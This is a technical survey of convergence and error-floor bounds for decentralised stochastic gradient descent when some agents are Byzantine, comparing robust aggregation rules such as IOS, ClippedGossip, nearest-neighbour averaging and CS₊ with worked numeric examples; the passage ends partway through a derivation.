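# Error bounds for decentralised stochastic gradient descent with Byzantine agents in non-convex learning

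## Decentralised training, Byzantine agents and what an error bound says

Decentralised stochastic gradient descent (decentralised SGD) trains one machine-learning model on many computers without a central server. Each computer, or agent, holds its own data and its own copy of the model. It repeatedly adjusts its copy to fit its data slightly better, exchanges copies with the few agents it is directly linked to, and averages the copies it receives. The method suits data that cannot be moved because of privacy rules, and devices that can reach only their neighbours, such as the nodes of a sensor network.

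The averaging step is also the weak point. An agent with faulty hardware, corrupted data or a hostile operator, called a Byzantine agent, can send its neighbours anything, and averaging spreads the damage. Agents that follow the algorithm are called honest. Several groups have proved bounds on the damage, and most of these bounds have the same form. After T training steps, the error is at most the sum of a term that shrinks to zero as T grows and an error floor that remains however long training lasts. The main question in this field is how large the error floor must be and what it depends on.

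### The objective and the algorithm

Write x for the model, a vector of d numbers, and F_i(x; ξ) for its loss on a data sample ξ that agent i draws. Agent i's own loss f_i(x) is the average of F_i(x; ξ) over its data. With H the set of honest agents and |H| their number, the training problem is to minimise

f(x) = (1/|H|) Σ_{i∈H} f_i(x).

The objective f leaves out the Byzantine agents' losses because their data may be unreliable or adversarial (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026, *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*) and there is no reason to fit it. No honest agent knows which agents belong to H, so none of them could write down the function they are trying to minimise.

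A training step has three stages, which Wu, Chen and Ling (2022), in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules*, call computation, communication and aggregation. Agent i computes a stochastic gradient g_i(t), meaning the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of its data, and moves its model against it with step size η:

x_i(t+½) = x_i(t) − η g_i(t).

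It sends x_i(t+½) to its neighbours and receives theirs. Then it takes a weighted average:

x_i(t+1) = Σ_j w_ij x_j(t+½).

Here w_ij is the weight that agent i gives to agent j's model. Agent i also keeps some weight, w_ii, for its own.

### The mixing matrix and the spectral gap

The weights form the mixing matrix W. In the standard analysis, *A Unified Theory of Decentralized SGD with Changing Topology and Local Updates* (Koloskova, Loizou and colleagues, 2020), W is symmetric, its entries lie between 0 and 1, and every row and column sums to 1. The entry w_ij is zero if agents i and j have no link. Because the columns sum to 1, averaging moves the individual models towards each other but leaves their mean unchanged. Under the common Metropolis–Hastings rule, two linked agents give each other the weight 1/(1 + m), where m is the number of neighbours of the better-connected one. Each agent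 gives its remaining weight to its own model.

For example, in a ring of four agents, each agent has two neighbours and gives weight 1/3 to its own model and to each neighbour's. If the models are single numbers and the agents start with 12, 0, 0 and 0, they hold 4, 4, 0 and 4 after one round of averaging and 4, 8/3, 8/3 and 8/3 after two. The mean stays at 3. The mean squared distance of the models from their average, called the consensus distance, goes from 27 to 3 to 1/3, falling by a factor of nine each round.

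The factor comes from the eigenvalues of W. If all four agents hold the same number, averaging changes nothing, which corresponds to the eigenvalue 1. The pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) shrinks to a third of its size in one round, and so does (0, 1, 0, −1). The alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) also shrinks to a third, with its signs reversed, so its eigenvalue is −1/3. Any disagreement is a mixture of these three patterns. The spectral gap γ is 1 minus the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues other than the leading 1, and for this ring γ = 2/3. In general, writing x̄ for the average model,

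‖Wx − x̄‖ ≤ (1 − γ) ‖x − x̄‖,

so distances shrink by a factor of at least 1 − γ per round and squared distances by (1 − γ)².

The absolute value matters because disagreement also shrinks slowly when the second eigenvalue is close to −1. This happens when two agents each give nearly all their weight to the other, and so nearly swap models every round. *On the Spectral Dependence of Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Tracking* (Alghunaim, Cai and Sayed, 2026) computes the exact long-run disagreement in such a two-agent case, for a variant of decentralised SGD on a strongly convex problem. With identical losses and a sufficiently small step size, the disagreement grows as the inverse cube of the gap as the eigenvalue approaches −1.

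For a complete network with equal weights, γ is 1 and the agents agree fully after one round. Agreement is much slower on sparse networks. A ring of 100 agents with weights of 1/3 has a gap of about 0.0013, so a single round may remove as little as 0.13% of the disagreement. As the number of agents n grows, the gap falls like 1/n² on a ring and like 1/n on a two-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around.

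### Smoothness, noise and heterogeneity

Almost every result in this field rests on three assumptions. The first is smoothness: gradients do not change abruptly. There is a constant L such that for every honest agent i and all models x and y,

‖∇f_i(x) − ∇f_i(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖.

Decentralised training needs smoothness because each agent computes its gradient at its own model instead of at the network average. Smoothness limits the resulting error to at most a constant times the distance between the two models.

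Gradient noise σ² limits how far a stochastic gradient strays from the agent's true gradient. The stochastic gradient must be right on average, and

E‖∇F_i(x; ξ) − ∇f_i(x)‖² ≤ σ².

Larger batches reduce the noise: averaging over 100 independent samples divides σ² by 100.

Heterogeneity ζ² limits how far the honest agents' true gradients differ from one another:

(1/|H|) Σ_{i∈H} ‖∇f_i(x) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ ζ² for every x.

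Increasing the batch size does not help here, because the agents' data differ. Suppose the four agents of the ring have losses ½(x − z_i)², with targets z_i of 12, 0, 0 and 0. Their gradients are x − 12, x, x and x, and the average gradient is x − 3. The mean squared deviation is 27 for every x, so ζ² = 27. Wu and colleagues instead assume a limit on the largest squared deviation, which would have to be 81 for these agents.

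Requiring a single ζ² to hold for every x is a strong assumption that fails even for ordinary least-squares regression, so some authors use weaker versions that let the spread grow with the gradient norm.

### Why the bounds concern gradients

For a convex loss, one can hope to prove that training approaches the lowest possible value. Neural networks have non-convex losses, with many valleys and flat places, and no general theorem of that sort is available for them. What smoothness does allow is a short accounting argument. If an algorithm takes exact gradient steps with η ≤ 1/L, every step lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇f(x(t))‖². The total decrease over T steps cannot exceed the distance from the starting loss to the lowest possible loss, f_min. Dividing by T gives

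(1/T) Σ_t ‖∇f(x(t))‖² ≤ 2 (f(x(0)) − f_min) / (ηT).

If the gradient stayed large for long, the loss would have to fall below its minimum. The decentralised theorems refine this argument. They usually bound (1/T) Σ_t E‖∇f(x̄(t))‖², the expected squared gradient norm at the honest agents' average model, averaged over time. When this is small, at least one of the average models x̄(t) is nearly stationary in expectation, and so is a randomly chosen one.

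That is a modest guarantee, because a stationary point can be a good minimum, a poor one, a saddle or even a local maximum, as x = 0 is for the function x⁴/4 − x²/2. A small gradient doesn't imply a small loss either, since a long gentle slope has a small gradient all the way down. The extra condition usually used to connect the two is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, ‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ 2μ(f(x) − f_min) for some μ > 0. Under it, a squared gradient norm of ε means that the loss is within ε/(2μ) of its minimum. The condition may not hold for a particular neural network, and Ruan and colleagues prove their results both with and without it.

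There is a further catch in the decentralised case, which is that no agent holds x̄. Smoothness gives

‖∇f(x_i)‖² ≤ 2‖∇f(x̄)‖² + 2L²‖x_i − x̄‖²,

so a bound at the average model says something about agent i only together with a bound on the disagreement. The difference can be large. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, trained image classifiers on a network of two tightly knit groups with a single link between them, without any attackers and with the same kind of data everywhere. Under two outlier-resistant averaging rules, the average model within each group was more than 80% accurate, while the average over both groups was less than 30% accurate. The groups had settled at different critical points, and the midpoint between two good models was a bad one.

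### The rate without attackers

Koloskova and colleagues give the standard rate for decentralised SGD when every agent is honest. They state it as the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy. Solved for the accuracy after T steps, and with F₀ for f(x(0)) − f_min, it becomes

(1/T) Σ_t E‖∇f(x̄(t))‖² = O( √(LF₀σ²/(nT)) + (LF₀(ζ/γ + σ/√γ)/T)^(2/3) + LF₀/(γT) ).

Every term goes to zero as T grows. If T increases a hundredfold, the first term falls by a factor of 10, the second by about 22 and the last by 100. The step size η has to be smaller for longer runs, because with a fixed η some error from the noise would remain.

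The first term falls most slowly, so it dominates the error in long runs. It contains neither ζ nor γ, and it shrinks as agents are added, so doubling the number of agents halves the steps needed for the same accuracy. Heterogeneous data and a sparse network affect only the terms that fall faster, though on a sparse network it can take very many steps (the transient complexity) before those terms become negligible. Honest agents with very different data therefore train more slowly but can still eventually reach a stationary point of f, whereas attackers can prevent them from reaching one.

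### What a Byzantine agent can do

In the usual threat model, Byzantine agents know the data, models and algorithm of every honest agent, and they coordinate with one another. They can also send a different message to each neighbour, whereas an attacker in training with a server sends one message to one recipient. He and colleagues place few limits on attackers, who cannot alter an honest agent's memory or tamper with messages between two honest agents. All agents also act in synchronised rounds. Real faults rarely involve this much knowledge, but a guarantee against the worst possible behaviour also covers a broken sensor, without the need to model how sensors break.

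Plain averaging has no defence at all. Suppose agent j is Byzantine and wants its honest neighbour i to end the round with some model u. It sends

m = (u − Σ_{k≠j} w_ik x_k) / w_ij,

and the weighted average comes out as exactly u. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this for a server that combines workers' gradients, and the algebra is the same for an agent that averages its neighbours' models. A smaller weight w_ij does not help, since the attacker just sends a larger message. Only a weight of zero would, and for that the agent would have to know whom to exclude.

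In the ring of four, let agent 4 be Byzantine, let agents 1, 2 and 3 hold 4, 5 and 6, and ignore the gradient steps. Agent 4 tells agent 1 that its model is −9, so agent 1 computes (4 + 5 − 9)/3 = 0. It tells agent 3 that its model is 289, so agent 3 computes (5 + 6 + 289)/3 = 100. Agent 2 has no link to agent 4 and still holds 5. The honest agents, which had been close to agreement on 5, now hold 0, 5 and 100. In the next round agent 2 averages these values and arrives at 35, so the attack also corrupts an agent that never heard from the attacker.

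The danger therefore depends on the weight that honest agents give the attackers, and the number of attackers is a poor measure of it. One attacker linked to every agent can do more harm than many at the edge of the network. He and colleagues write δ_i for the total weight that honest agent i gives to Byzantine neighbours, and δ_max for the largest δ_i. In the ring, agents 1 and 3 each give the attacker a third of their weight, so δ_max = 1/3.

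The spectral gap needs adjusting as well, because only the links between honest agents can carry reliable information. He and colleagues delete the Byzantine agents and let each honest agent take back the weight it had given them. The ring becomes a chain in which agents 1 and 3 give 2/3 to themselves and 1/3 to agent 2. The eigenvalues are now 1, 2/3 and 0, so one attacker cuts the gap from 2/3 to 1/3. If the honest agents' network is disconnected, γ is zero and joint training is impossible, so the theorems assume that it stays connected. From here on, γ refers to the honest agents' network.

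### The vanishing part and the floor

A robust algorithm replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the pull of outlying messages. The resulting theorems have the form

(1/T) Σ_t E‖∇f(x̄(t))‖² ≤ R(T) + E_floor,

where R(T) goes to zero as T grows and E_floor does not depend on T. Wu and colleagues call the left-hand side, in the limit of infinitely many steps, the asymptotic learning error.

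A good model of the type is the theorem of He and colleagues for ClippedGossip, a rule that shortens any neighbour's message lying too far from the agent's own model. If δ_max is at most a small multiple of γ², and if agents smooth their gradients over time with momentum, the floor is of order

δ_max ζ² / γ².

The error floor grows with the attackers' weight and with the differences between the honest agents' data, and a poorly connected network magnifies both effects. Without attackers the floor vanishes, leaving a rate similar to that of attacker-free decentralised SGD but slightly faster because of the momentum. Attackers also slow the approach to the floor. The leading term in the number of steps is proportional to σ²(1/n + δ_max), compared with σ²/n without attackers. With 100 agents and δ_max = 0.1, that means eleven times as many steps, and adding more agents barely reduces the number.

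The error floor differs between theorems. For training with a server, Ruan and colleagues obtain a floor that, without momentum, includes the noise σ² as well as the heterogeneity. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) bounds the gradient at each honest agent's own model, which avoids the problem with x̄.

A floor in an upper bound limits the damage attackers can do, but the actual error may be far lower. Only a matching lower bound, a proof that some attack causes that much error, can show that the floor is more than a by-product of the proof. If an agent ignores its neighbours and trains alone until its own gradient is zero, ‖∇f(x)‖² equals ‖∇f(x) − ∇f_i(x)‖², which is of the order of the heterogeneity ζ². A theorem with a floor above that level does not establish that cooperation is worthwhile, and He and colleagues criticise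 earlier robust methods for offering no evidence that they beat training alone. Constants aside, their own floor is below that level when δ_max is below γ². They mention γ = 0.35 with 10% attackers as a case where their method is provably robust, and there the floor is about 0.8 ζ². For the chain with one attacker, δ_max/γ² is 3, so the theorem does not show that cooperation beats training alone.

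### One notation for several papers

The papers use different letters for the same quantities and reuse letters for different ones, so the table translates the main symbols. J is the matrix whose entries all equal 1 divided by the number of agents, so multiplying by J replaces every model with the average. μ₂ and μ_max are the smallest non-zero and the largest eigenvalues of the network's Laplacian matrix, which for the rings above is the identity matrix minus W.

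| Source | Gradient noise σ² | Heterogeneity ζ² | Byzantine weight δ_max | Spectral gap γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | σ² | ζ² | δ_max | γ = 1 − ‖W − J‖ |
| Koloskova and colleagues | σ̂² | ζ̂² | no attackers | p = 1 − ‖W − J‖² |
| Wu and colleagues | δ_in² | δ_out² (a maximum) | no symbol; they count neighbours | λ = 1 − ‖(I − J)W‖² |
| Gaucher and colleagues | σ² | ζ² | ηb, with η their averaging step size | γ = μ₂/μ_max |
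| Ruan and colleagues | σ² | G² | server, no network | server, no network |

Wu and colleagues use λ for the gap itself, whereas Li, Cao and Song write the gap as 1 − λ in *Improving the Robustness-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Learning over Sparse Networks*.

The last column uses three different definitions. For the ring of four honest agents, the unsquared gap is 2/3, the squared version is 8/9 and the Laplacian ratio is 1/2. The first two are related by p = 2γ − γ², so p lies between γ and 2γ, and replacing one with the other changes a bound only by a constant factor. The Laplacian ratio is the unsquared gap of a different mixing matrix, I − L/μ_max, where L is the Laplacian. This matrix gives the averaging step that Gaucher and colleagues make robust. Bounds with γ² in the denominator can therefore differ by a noticeable factor on the same network solely because of the choice of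 weights.

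## Robust averaging with neighbours: the rules and their one-step guarantees

Robust substitutes for the average were first designed for a central server, which receives a vector from every agent, combines them and sends one result back. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each coordinate separately. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the inputs. Krum outputs the input with the smallest total squared distance to the other inputs nearest it. These rules choose a point close to where most of the inputs lie, so a minority of attackers cannot move the result very far. This is enough with a server because every agent receives the same result, but on a network each agent combines a different set of vectors, so the agents' results can differ.

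### Why a median keeps two groups apart

Wu and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example they call the two-castle problem, which has six honest agents and no attackers. Agents 1, 2 and 3 form one castle and agents 4, 5 and 6 the other. Each agent is linked to the other two agents in its own castle and to two agents in the other castle. The model is a single number. Agents in the first castle have the loss (x − z₁)², those in the second have (x − z₂)², and each agent starts at the minimum of its own loss.

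Every gradient is then zero, so the gradient step changes nothing. Agent 1 holds z₁ and receives z₁, z₁, z₂ and z₂. The median of these five numbers is z₁, so agent 1 keeps its model. The same happens to the other five agents, and in every later round. Blending the median with the agent's own model does not help, since the two are equal. The geometric median and Krum also return the majority value. Averaging with equal weights would have cut the distance between the two castles' models to a fifth of its previous value in each round.

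Because of the deadlock, the agents gain nothing from cooperating. At each agent's own model, the squared gradient of f is (z₁ − z₂)², the same as after training alone. A bound at the average model would not reveal this failure, because the average is the midpoint, where f has its minimum.

Full deadlock is a worst case. Wu and colleagues also trained digit classifiers on a larger two-castle network, where each honest agent had images of only one digit. With no attack, the agents using the median came to agree almost exactly, but their shared model had 78% accuracy, against 92% for plain averaging. The same mechanism affects the previous section's example of two tightly knit groups joined by a single link. An agent at the bridge receives one message from the other side, and its own group outvotes that message every time.

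### The virtual mixing matrix

Agents can also agree and still solve the wrong problem. To describe how, Wu and colleagues compare the output of a robust rule with an average that the agent could compute only if it knew who was honest. Write A_i for the output of agent i's rule, and

x̂_i = Σ_j w_ij x_j

for a weighted average over agent i and its honest neighbours, with weights that sum to 1. The matrix W of these weights is the virtual mixing matrix, virtual because no agent ever applies it. The contraction constant c_W is a number for which

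‖A_i − x̂_i‖ ≤ c_W · max_j ‖x_j − x̂_i‖

at every honest agent, whatever the attackers send. The maximum runs over agent i and its honest neighbours. If c_W is 0, the rule recovers the honest average exactly. If it is 1, the output can be as far off as the most distant honest model. One rule can satisfy the inequality with several different matrices, and Wu and colleagues leave open how to find the best pair of W and c_W.

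The definition makes every row of W sum to 1 but puts no condition on the columns. Suppose the columns do not sum to 1, so that W is not doubly stochastic, and suppose the rule is otherwise perfect, with c_W = 0. Let the losses be ½(x − z_i)². There are non-negative numbers p_i, summing to 1, that satisfy Σ_i p_i w_ij = p_j for every j. For the combination y = Σ_i p_i x_i, a training step then gives

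y(t+1) = (1 − η) y(t) + η Σ_i p_i z_i.

So y moves towards Σ_i p_i z_i, whereas f has its minimum at the plain mean of the z_i. The agents are minimising an unintended weighted average of their losses.

Suppose each agent in the previous section's chain of three honest agents gives equal weight to every model it holds, which means 1/2 at the ends and 1/3 in the middle. Then p = (2/7, 3/7, 2/7). With targets 0, 12 and 0, the agents approach 36/7, about 5.1, instead of the correct value, 4. On a star of 100 agents, the hub ends up with about a third of the total weight instead of 1%. Many server rules correspond to equal weights of this kind when agents apply them to their neighbours.

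Metropolis–Hastings weights avoid the problem. Decentralised methods without attackers can also correct for a W that is not doubly stochastic by sending extra messages, but Wu and colleagues point out that attackers could falsify these messages too. They conclude that a rule for networks needs a small c_W and a doubly stochastic W. The median, the geometric median and Krum meet neither requirement, and their bounds on c_W exceed 1 even on a complete network.

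### Iterative outlier scissor

Wu and colleagues designed their own rule, iterative outlier scissor (IOS), to meet both requirements. The agents first set up Metropolis–Hastings weights over the whole network, attackers included. An attacker may lie about how many neighbours it has, but the lie cannot raise the weight it obtains from an agent with m neighbours above 1/(m + 1). In each round, agent i then does the following:

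1. It computes the weighted average of its own model and all the models it has received.
2. It discards the received model that lies farthest from this average. It never discards its own.
3. It repeats both steps on what remains until it has discarded q_i models.
4. It outputs the weighted average of the rest, with the weights rescaled to sum to 1.

Each agent i has to know q_i, an upper limit on the number of its Byzantine neighbours. Let ω_i be the total weight of its q_i heaviest neighbours. Wu and colleagues prove that if ω_i < 1/3 at every agent, IOS has a doubly stochastic virtual mixing matrix, in which each agent takes back the weight it gave to Byzantine neighbours. Under the same condition, c_W is at most the largest value of 12ω_i/(1 − 3ω_i) over all agents.

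The requirement on W is therefore easy to meet, but the one on c_W is hard. The bound on c_W drops below 1 only when ω_i is below 1/15. Wu and colleagues' proof that the agents reach agreement requires a much smaller c_W, below p/(8√|H|), where p is the squared version of the spectral gap. On a complete network with a single attacker, the bound on c_W is small enough to guarantee this only when there are more than about 9,200 honest agents.

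### ClippedGossip

Discarding a message throws away whatever information it carried. ClippedGossip, the rule of He and colleagues, keeps every message and limits how far it can pull:

x_i⁺ = x_i + Σ_j w_ij Clip(x_j − x_i, τ_i).

Clip(z, τ) leaves z unchanged if its length is at most τ and otherwise scales it down to length τ. The reference point is the agent's own model, the only model the agent can trust.

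The choice of the clipping radius τ_i is a trade-off. Attackers with total weight δ_i can move the agent by at most δ_i τ_i, which argues for a small radius. But clipping also shortens honest messages. One at distance a > τ_i loses a − τ_i, which is at most a²/τ_i. With

S_i = Σ_{j honest} w_ij ‖x_i − x_j‖²,

the honest messages together lose at most S_i/τ_i. The sum S_i/τ_i + δ_i τ_i is smallest at

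τ_i = √(S_i/δ_i),

where the two parts are equal and the total is 2√(δ_i S_i). This is the theoretical radius of He and colleagues, except that theirs has an expectation over the randomness of training inside S_i.

No agent can compute this radius, because the sum runs over honest neighbours only and δ_i is the true weight of the attackers. If an agent summed over all neighbours instead, an attacker could enlarge the radius that limits it by sending a value very far from the agent's own. In practice, He and colleagues take the nearest neighbours up to a total weight of 1 − δ_max and set τ_i to the square root of the sum of their weighted squared distances. This needs only a guess at δ_max. It also leaves out the division by δ_i, so with δ_i = 0.1 the practical radius is about a third of the theoretical one even if the nearest neighbours are exactly the honest ones. He and colleagues report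 that the rule works well in their tests, but their theorems do not cover it.

Theorem I of He and colleagues is for the theoretical radius. Let D be the consensus distance before the step and x̄ the honest average. Then

(1/|H|) Σ_{i∈H} E‖x_i⁺ − x̄‖² ≤ (1 − γ + c√δ_max)² D,

E‖x̄⁺ − x̄‖² ≤ c² δ_max D.

The proof follows from the trade-off. Averaging over honest agents alone would reduce √D by the factor 1 − γ. Clipping adds an error whose square is at most 4δ_i S_i at agent i. The average of S_i over the agents is at most 4D, so the mean squared clipping error is at most 16 δ_max D. He et al. use an inequality that also allows for a gradient step and get 32 δ_max D, hence c = √32, or about 5.7.

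Without attackers, the theorem gives the ordinary factor (1 − γ)². If the agents already agree, D is 0 and no attack can separate them. When there are attackers and the agents disagree, the theorem guarantees that the step reduces disagreement only if c√δ_max < γ. With the constant in the proof, this means δ_max < γ²/32, or about 0.4% at γ = 0.35. The 10% of attackers that He and colleagues mention for such a network is far more than the proof covers with these constants.

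### Nearest-neighbour averaging

In *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) also use the agent's own model as the reference point. In their rule, nearest-neighbour averaging (NNA), an agent instead drops the f received models farthest from its own and averages the others with equal weights. The agent must know f, an upper limit on the number of attackers among the n agents.

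Farhadkhani and colleagues study a setting that is narrower than those in the other papers, because every agent can talk to every other, but more demanding, because messages may arrive late. An attacker could stall the system by sending nothing, so each agent waits for only n − f − 1 messages and then drops f of those. The messages it receives may include all the attackers' and omit those of honest but slow neighbours. To compensate, the paper adds a broadcast protocol that prevents an attacker from sending different models to different agents.

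NNA does not behave like multiplication by a matrix. A tiny change in one message can alter which models the agent drops, and the output jumps. Farhadkhani and colleagues therefore introduced a guarantee that makes no reference to a matrix. An aggregation step satisfies (α, λ)-reduction if, for any starting models and any attack,

(1/|H|) Σ_{i∈H} ‖x_i⁺ − x̄⁺‖² ≤ α D and ‖x̄⁺ − x̄‖² ≤ λ D.

The number α limits the disagreement that is left, and λ limits how far the attackers have dragged the honest average. For n ≥ 11f, Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that one round of NNA achieves

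α = 9.88 f/(n − f) and λ = 9f/(n − f).

At the limit n = 11f this gives α = 0.988, which is barely a contraction. With more than n/11 and up to nearly n/5 attackers, their proof needs a number of rounds that grows like log n before each gradient step.

### Robust gossip and the CS₊ threshold

Gaucher and colleagues found that clipping and trimming around one's own model are two cases of a single scheme, which they call F-RG, for robust gossip with an aggregation rule F:

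x_i⁺ = x_i − η F((w_ij, x_i − x_j) for all neighbours j).

Here η is the averaging step size, not the learning rate. If F is the plain weighted sum, the update is ordinary averaging. F is applied to differences between models, not the models themselves. This matters on a sparse network because an agent that robustly averages its neighbours' models replaces its own model with an estimate of the centre of its neighbourhood's models, which is generally not the centre of the whole network's. Summing differences preserves the symmetry that keeps the honest agents' average model unchanged when there is no attack.

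What remains is to find a good F. Write z_j for the difference x_i − x_j, and let b be an upper limit on the total weight of any honest agent's Byzantine neighbours. F is a (b, ρ)-robust summation if

‖F(w, z) − Σ_{j∈S} w_j z_j‖² ≤ ρ b Σ_{j∈S} w_j ‖z_j‖²

for every possible set S of honest neighbours that leaves out a weight of at most b. The right-hand side contains honest differences only. An agent whose honest neighbours all agree with it must therefore not move at all, whatever the attackers send. This rules out a clipping threshold fixed in advance, which would let attackers push by the same amount even after the honest agents had converged.

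Gaucher and colleagues propose a threshold, CS₊, that adapts to the messages. The agent takes the largest τ for which neighbours with a total weight of at least 2b lie at distance τ or more. If all weights are 1 and b is a whole number, τ is the 2b-th largest distance. The agent clips every difference to τ and adds up the results.

The factor 2 ensures that honest neighbours with a weight of at least b lie at distance τ or beyond, because attackers have a weight of at most b. The attackers therefore cannot pull harder than these honest messages do. Less than 2b of weight lies strictly beyond τ, so few honest messages are shortened. Combining these two facts with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives ρ = 2, as in Theorem 4.1 of Gaucher and colleagues. The same theorem gives ρ = 4 for trimming, where the agent drops the longest differences up to a weight of b and adds up the others. On a complete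 network with equal weights, this trimming rule is the same as NNA when every message arrives on time.

ClippedGossip with its theoretical radius also has ρ = 4, even though the radius depends on information that no agent has. Gaucher and colleagues construct another oracle threshold, computed from the honest neighbours alone, and prove that it reaches ρ = 1, the best possible value. It is not known whether any rule that agents can run reaches 1.

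The bound for the whole network is Theorem 3.3 of Gaucher and colleagues. If 2ρb ≤ μ₂ and η ≤ 1/μ_max, with both Laplacian eigenvalues taken on the honest network, then

(1/|H|) Σ_{i∈H} ‖x_i⁺ − x̄‖² ≤ (1 − η(μ₂ − 2ρb)) D,

‖x̄⁺ − x̄‖² ≤ 2ρbη D.

The proof treats the step as ordinary averaging plus an error ηE_i at each agent. Let Q be half the sum of w_ij ‖x_i − x_j‖² over all ordered pairs of honest neighbours. Adding up the definition of robust summation over the agents gives Σ‖E_i‖² ≤ 2ρbQ, so the differences between neighbours that drive the averaging also bound the error. The total squared distance from x̄ falls by at least ηQ − ηΣ‖E_i‖²/μ₂, which is at least η(1 − 2ρb/μ₂)Q, and Q is at least μ₂ times the total squared distance.

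An agent that uses CS₊ must know b and a safe value of η. With Metropolis–Hastings weights, μ_max is at most 2, so η = 1/2 is always safe and the agent needs no information about the rest of the network. If each agent proceeds as soon as the missing messages have a total weight of at most b, instead of waiting for all of them, the guarantee still holds with ρ doubled.

### One step with five honest agents and one attacker

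Let five honest agents hold the models 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11. Their average is 5 and their consensus distance is 10. Each honest agent is linked to the other four and to a single attacker. All weights are 1, so b = 1, μ₂ = μ_max = 5 and η = 1/5.

Consider the agent that holds 4. Its honest neighbours differ from it by −2, −1, +1 and +7. These add up to 5, and the agent would move to 4 + 5/5 = 5, the exact average. Now the attacker sends 100, a difference of +96:

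- With the plain sum, the agent moves to 4 + 101/5 = 24.2.
- Trimming drops the longest difference, +96, and the agent moves to 5.
- CS₊ sets the threshold to the second-largest distance, 7. The attacker's +96 becomes +7, the sum is 12 and the agent moves to 6.4.

Trimming looks better under a crude attack, but a more careful attack can make it do worse than CS₊. Suppose the attacker sends −2.9, a difference of −6.9. Trimming drops the longest difference, which is now the honest +7, and keeps the attacker's. The sum is −8.9, and the agent moves to 2.2, away from the average. Under CS₊ the threshold is 6.9, so the honest +7 shrinks to +6.9 and cancels the attacker's −6.9. The sum is then −2, and the agent moves to 3.6. IOS does no better than trimming here, because an attacker can send −3.9 without being removed, which leaves the agent at about 2.0.

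Robust summation bounds the squared error of the sum by a multiple of the total of the honest squared differences, which here is 4 + 1 + 1 + 49 = 55. For trimming, the squared error is 13.9², or 193, close to its bound of 4 × 55 = 220. For CS₊, it is 49, and the bound is 2 × 55 = 110. The theoretical radius of ClippedGossip would be √55, about 7.4, close to the CS₊ threshold. An agent that included the attacker's +96 in the same formula would get a radius of 96.3 and would not clip the attacker's message.

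Now let the attacker treat every honest agent this way. It sends each one a model that lies almost as far away as the agent's farthest honest neighbour, on the opposite side. Rounded, the results are:

| | Honest models | Average | Consensus distance | Mean squared distance from the old average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 2, 3, 4, 5, 11 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| After trimming | 1.4, 1.8, 2.2, 2.6, 8.6 | 3.3 | 7.1 | 9.95 |
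| After CS₊ | 3.2, 3.4, 3.6, 3.8, 6.8 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

Trimming brings the agents closer together, but it also moves their average, which cancels almost all of the gain. Theorem 3.3 gives no guarantee for trimming here, because 2ρb = 8 exceeds μ₂ = 5. For CS₊, 2ρb = 4, and the theorem bounds the mean squared distance from the old average by 8. The actual value under this attack is 2.5, so the bound is loose.

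### How the three guarantees relate

The contraction constant and (b, ρ)-robust summation both describe a single agent's calculation, while (α, λ)-reduction describes the outcome for the whole network. Proofs about training need a network-wide guarantee, so it matters how much weaker a single-agent guarantee becomes when converted into one.

Converting a robust summation guarantee into (α, λ)-reduction loses little. Let γ = μ₂/μ_max and θ = 2ρb/μ₂. With η = 1/μ_max, Theorem 3.3 gives (α, λ)-reduction with α = 1 − γ(1 − θ) and λ = γθ. Theorem I of He and colleagues also converts directly, with α = (1 − γ + c√δ_max)² and λ = c²δ_max.

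The contraction constant c_W gives a loose bound in terms of the consensus distance because it measures the error relative to the distance of the farthest honest neighbour. A single outlying agent's squared distance from the average can be up to |H| times the consensus distance. A proof that starts from c_W has to allow for this at every agent, which introduces a factor of √|H| into the condition for agreement. Robust summation avoids this factor by using a weighted sum of squared distances, in which an outlier contributes only one term.

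To see the difference in numbers, take a complete network of 100 honest agents and 5 attackers:

| Rule | Source of the bound | α | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClippedGossip, theoretical radius | He and colleagues | 1.64 | 1.52 |
| ClippedGossip, theoretical radius | Gaucher and colleagues | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| NNA, late messages allowed | Farhadkhani and colleagues | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| NNA, all messages on time | Gaucher and colleagues | 0.4 | 0.4 |
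| CS₊ | Gaucher and colleagues | 0.2 | 0.2 |

For IOS, c_W is at most 0.67 on this network, and the agreement theorem requires about 0.012.

These numbers are upper bounds, so a smaller one may come from a better proof rather than a better rule. ClippedGossip appears twice, with a useless bound and a good one that differ only because of the analysis. The advantage of CS₊ over trimming has firmer support, since the five-agent example shows an attack under which trimming does worse.

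Repeating the averaging step does not improve the guarantee indefinitely. Each repetition shrinks the disagreement between agents, but the attackers also move the average a little further from where it started. Later steps cannot undo this drift because no agent has a record of the original average. For CS₊ on the network in the table, one step leaves the agents at a mean squared distance of at most 0.2 D from the original average. After very many steps they agree exactly, but the bound of Gaucher and colleagues allows the point of agreement to lie at a squared distance of up to 0.65 D from the original average.

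## From one aggregation step to an error floor

The constants α and λ describe a single round of averaging. Training repeats that round thousands of times, and before each one the honest agents take a gradient step on their own data, which pulls their models apart again. The attackers can move the honest average by at most √λ times the spread of the honest models, so they could not move it at all if those models were identical. The size of the error floor therefore depends on how much the honest models still differ once training has stabilised.

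### How far apart the honest models stay

Suppose all honest agents run plain SGD without momentum, starting from the same model. Let D_t be the expected consensus distance at the start of round t, and let D_{t+½} be its value after the gradient step, just before aggregation. The square root s_t = √D_t, which measures distance instead of squared distance, is easier to follow.

A gradient step widens the spread because the agents' stochastic gradients differ. If all agents computed their gradients at the same model, the mean squared distance of these gradients from their average would be at most σ² + ζ² in expectation. In fact each agent uses its own model, and by smoothness this adds at most L·s_t to the spread of the gradients. One step of size η therefore turns a spread of s_t into at most (1 + ηL)s_t + η√(σ² + ζ²). Aggregation then multiplies the spread by at most √α:

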